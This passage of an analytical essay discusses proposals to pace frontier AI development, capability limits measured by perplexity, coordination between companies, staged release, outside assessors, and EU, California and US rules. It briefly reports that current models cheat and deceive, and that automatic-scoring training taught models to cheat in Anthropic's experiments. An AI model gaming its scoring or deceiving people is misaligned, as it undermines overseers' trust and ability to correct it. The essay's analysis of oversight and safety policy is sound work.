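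Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says pacing progress does not mean halting it, and that Anthropic will take the first step whatever others do.

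The obvious objection to slowing AI development is that people would die waiting for its benefits. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and slowing down postpones this by one year. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. If it would kill a million people, the smallest death toll that counted as catastrophic in the MIT study, the delay would have to lower the probability from 100% to zero to save as many lives as it lost. The case for slowing all AI development therefore depends on very large harms, while smaller ones justify precautions that cause less delay.

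The value of a pause also depends on using the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the worrying behaviour, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that a year or two spent studying current models, which do cheat and deceive, could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is more persuasive than a general appeal for time, though he does not estimate how much the risk would fall.

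Pachocki gives reasons not to stop AI development altogether. He notes that much of what researchers know about alignment and monitoring came from general progress in AI. He considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, because people will need capable and trustworthy AI to secure computer systems against other AI. He does not think this excuses recklessness.

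### Limits on ability, and a halt

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further than Pachocki's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before moving from one limit to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

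A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words every time. Better models have lower perplexity.

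Developers can use better algorithms to get around a limit on computing power, but those algorithms also reduce perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity would be harder to avoid this way. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity does not account for the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on perplexity would push them to do more second-stage training.

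A limit on first-stage perplexity would have completely missed the improvement in DeepSeek's mathematics model, whose score more than quadrupled through further training. Such a limit could also make things worse if it pushed companies towards more training by automatic scoring, the kind that taught models to cheat in Anthropic's experiments. Because progress has many sources, limiting one moves effort to the others. A workable limit would probably have to combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do.

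In November, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

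The argument for an injunction is hard to dismiss. If a company believes its product might kill everyone, it is odd that the law lets it carry on. An injunction would also bind five competitors at once, which no company can do by holding back alone. But it would not bind developers in China, and it would stop safety research that needs the newest models. If the case succeeded, executives might also learn to keep their worries to themselves, which would make harms harder to foresee.

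In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Whether one developer's restraint achieves anything

A common objection to asking an AI company to be careful is that its competitors will not be. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Simple arithmetic supports their view. If five developers each have an independent 50% chance of making a dangerous discovery, stopping one lowers the chance that at least one of them makes it only from about 97% to 94%.

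A company that holds back on its own delays AI progress, but by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it is four months ahead and stops, the rival reaches the same point at most four months later than the company would have. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, which no company can achieve alone unless it is that far ahead.

Amodei proposes what he calls a race to the top. When new employees join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field.

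There is some evidence that companies copy each other's precautions. OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access, and OpenAI announced similar arrangements a month later. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures within weeks of OpenAI's and said he was responding in kind. But the attack on Hugging Face and government pressure could explain the recent cases just as well. These steps also required much less sacrifice than delaying a model would, and competitors have the most reason not to copy restraint that requires large sacrifices.

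An agreement would remove that reason if each company could trust the others to keep it. Suppose a company would gain $5 billion by secretly breaking a limit and would lose $20 billion if caught. Cheating would then lose money on average if the chance of detection exceeded 25%. But if the company expected to gain $100 billion, the same penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain, so inspectors would have to catch the breach early enough to stop it.

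Companies therefore need to reveal more about their work before an agreement on pace can mean much. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track how much of AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Amodei also warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

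AI companies lack the conditions that helped the 1974 pause in genetic engineering succeed, so setting an example will probably not be enough to produce a long slowdown. An example may still make an agreement easier, because a government can hardly require a practice that no company has shown to be possible.

### Precautions that need no description of the harm

A developer that can't influence competitors can still limit the damage from its own models by releasing them in stages, even when it can't predict what will go wrong. If a company gives a model to 10,000 people first, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any fault that affects one user in 3,300. It has only about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that affects one user in 100,000, which would affect 8,000 people at ChatGPT's size. Somebody also has to recognise the fault, and the users who tried the flattering version of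 GPT-4o liked it.

Safety margins protect against tests that underestimate a model's ability and against rapid progress between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, tests capture only 80% of its real ability, and that ability grows by 10% a month. A company that tests every three months should act when the measured score reaches 60, because 80 ÷ 1.1³ is about 60. If ability grows by 20% a month, the company needs a wider margin and should act at 46. A margin can compensate for wrong numbers, as the exaggerated assumptions in the atmospheric ignition study did, but not for an ability that nobody tests.

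A developer that can withdraw a system can limit every kind of continuing harm it causes. A company that hosts its own model can do this in principle, but users' attachment to a model can make it harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Keeping the previous version available, practising the switch, and warning business customers not to depend on a single model would make withdrawal easier.

Outside assessors can notice problems that no test covers, because they talk to staff and see internal records. Anthropic has given six METR staff this kind of access and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has done so. OpenAI has agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI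 can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Assessors who can look only where the company has agreed are less likely to find a problem that neither side expected.

When one company reports an unexpected incident, others can learn from it. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found intrusions it had missed. According to Amodei, the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

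Only one of these regimes requires companies to look for harms beyond a fixed list. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four dangers that developers of the most capable models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also requires them to look for other systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to such things as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people will use it. This is the right requirement for unintended harm, but it relies on foresight that the researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues rarely exercised. A company could comply by listing familiar subjects, as many authors did in their NeurIPS statements.

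The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but whether or not they sign, the EU's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is one way to show compliance.

| Precaution | What can escape it | Is it binding? |
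|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Rare faults, and effects of mass use | Generally no |
| Safety margins | Abilities that nobody tests | Generally no, beyond companies' own frameworks |
| Ability to withdraw a system | Damage already done, and copied models | Generally no |
| Outside assessors inside companies | Whatever the company does not show them | No, they work under agreements with the companies |
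| Incident reporting | Events that nobody notices | Yes, for serious incidents in the EU and California |
| Search for further systemic risks | Harms that nobody imagines | Yes in the EU, though the code's method is optional |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines which events count as critical incidents, so it might not cover a new kind of harm.

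The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that its commitments are voluntary. The accord had no deadlines until December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies have now accepted.

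| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

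The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording is useful because it covers any unexpected access, whatever the model does next. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the Accord does not penalise companies that ignore their findings. Basu (2026) summarised the Accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

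### Who has to prove what

More's principle requires critics to prove that a technology is dangerous, while the strict precautionary principle requires developers to prove that it is safe. The difference matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it nearly always is for harms that nobody has described.

A simple calculation suggests that neither rule should apply everywhere. Let B be the benefit lost by blocking a safe system and L the net loss from allowing a harmful one. If p is the probability that the system is harmful, allowing it is better on average when

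p < B / (B + L)

If releasing a harmful system and holding back a safe one are equally bad, a company may release a system as long as harm is less likely than not. If the loss would be 19 times the benefit, the company needs to be 95% sure that the system is safe, and if the loss would be 999 times the benefit, it needs to be 99.9% sure. The developer's burden of proof should therefore grow with the size of the possible loss and how hard it is to reverse. A scheduling assistant can go on sale unless somebody shows a problem, but a model that could copy itself across the internet should stay in the laboratory until its developer shows why it won't. Acemoglu and Lensman's ordering of uses from least to most dangerous supports the same conclusion.

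A rule that required proof that a system has no undescribed faults would ban everything, because nobody can prove that. Developers can, however, show that their monitoring catches faults that testers have planted, that they can shut a system down within an hour, and that an agent cannot leave its test environment even when it tries. A regulator could reasonably demand this evidence from the developer, who has the models and the records. Leaving critics to provide it would repeat the mistake officials made with leaded petrol. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, similarly calls for binding tests like those for aircraft.

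The people who make these arguments have money at stake, though their interests don't always favor the position one would expect. Full-speed development sells Nvidia's chips, but Hong points out that guarding against rogue agents would sell chips too. Anthropic might profit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for pacing. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but argues that shared limits can protect a leader from its challengers, so outsiders should not leave the leader to write them.

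Public Citizen doesn't sell AI models, but campaign groups depend on worried supporters, and METR depends on the companies for its access. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, and the calculations above come out the same whoever does them, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. For example, OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its loss figures, and Huang's advice to hold back unready products could delay some of his own sales if his customers followed it.
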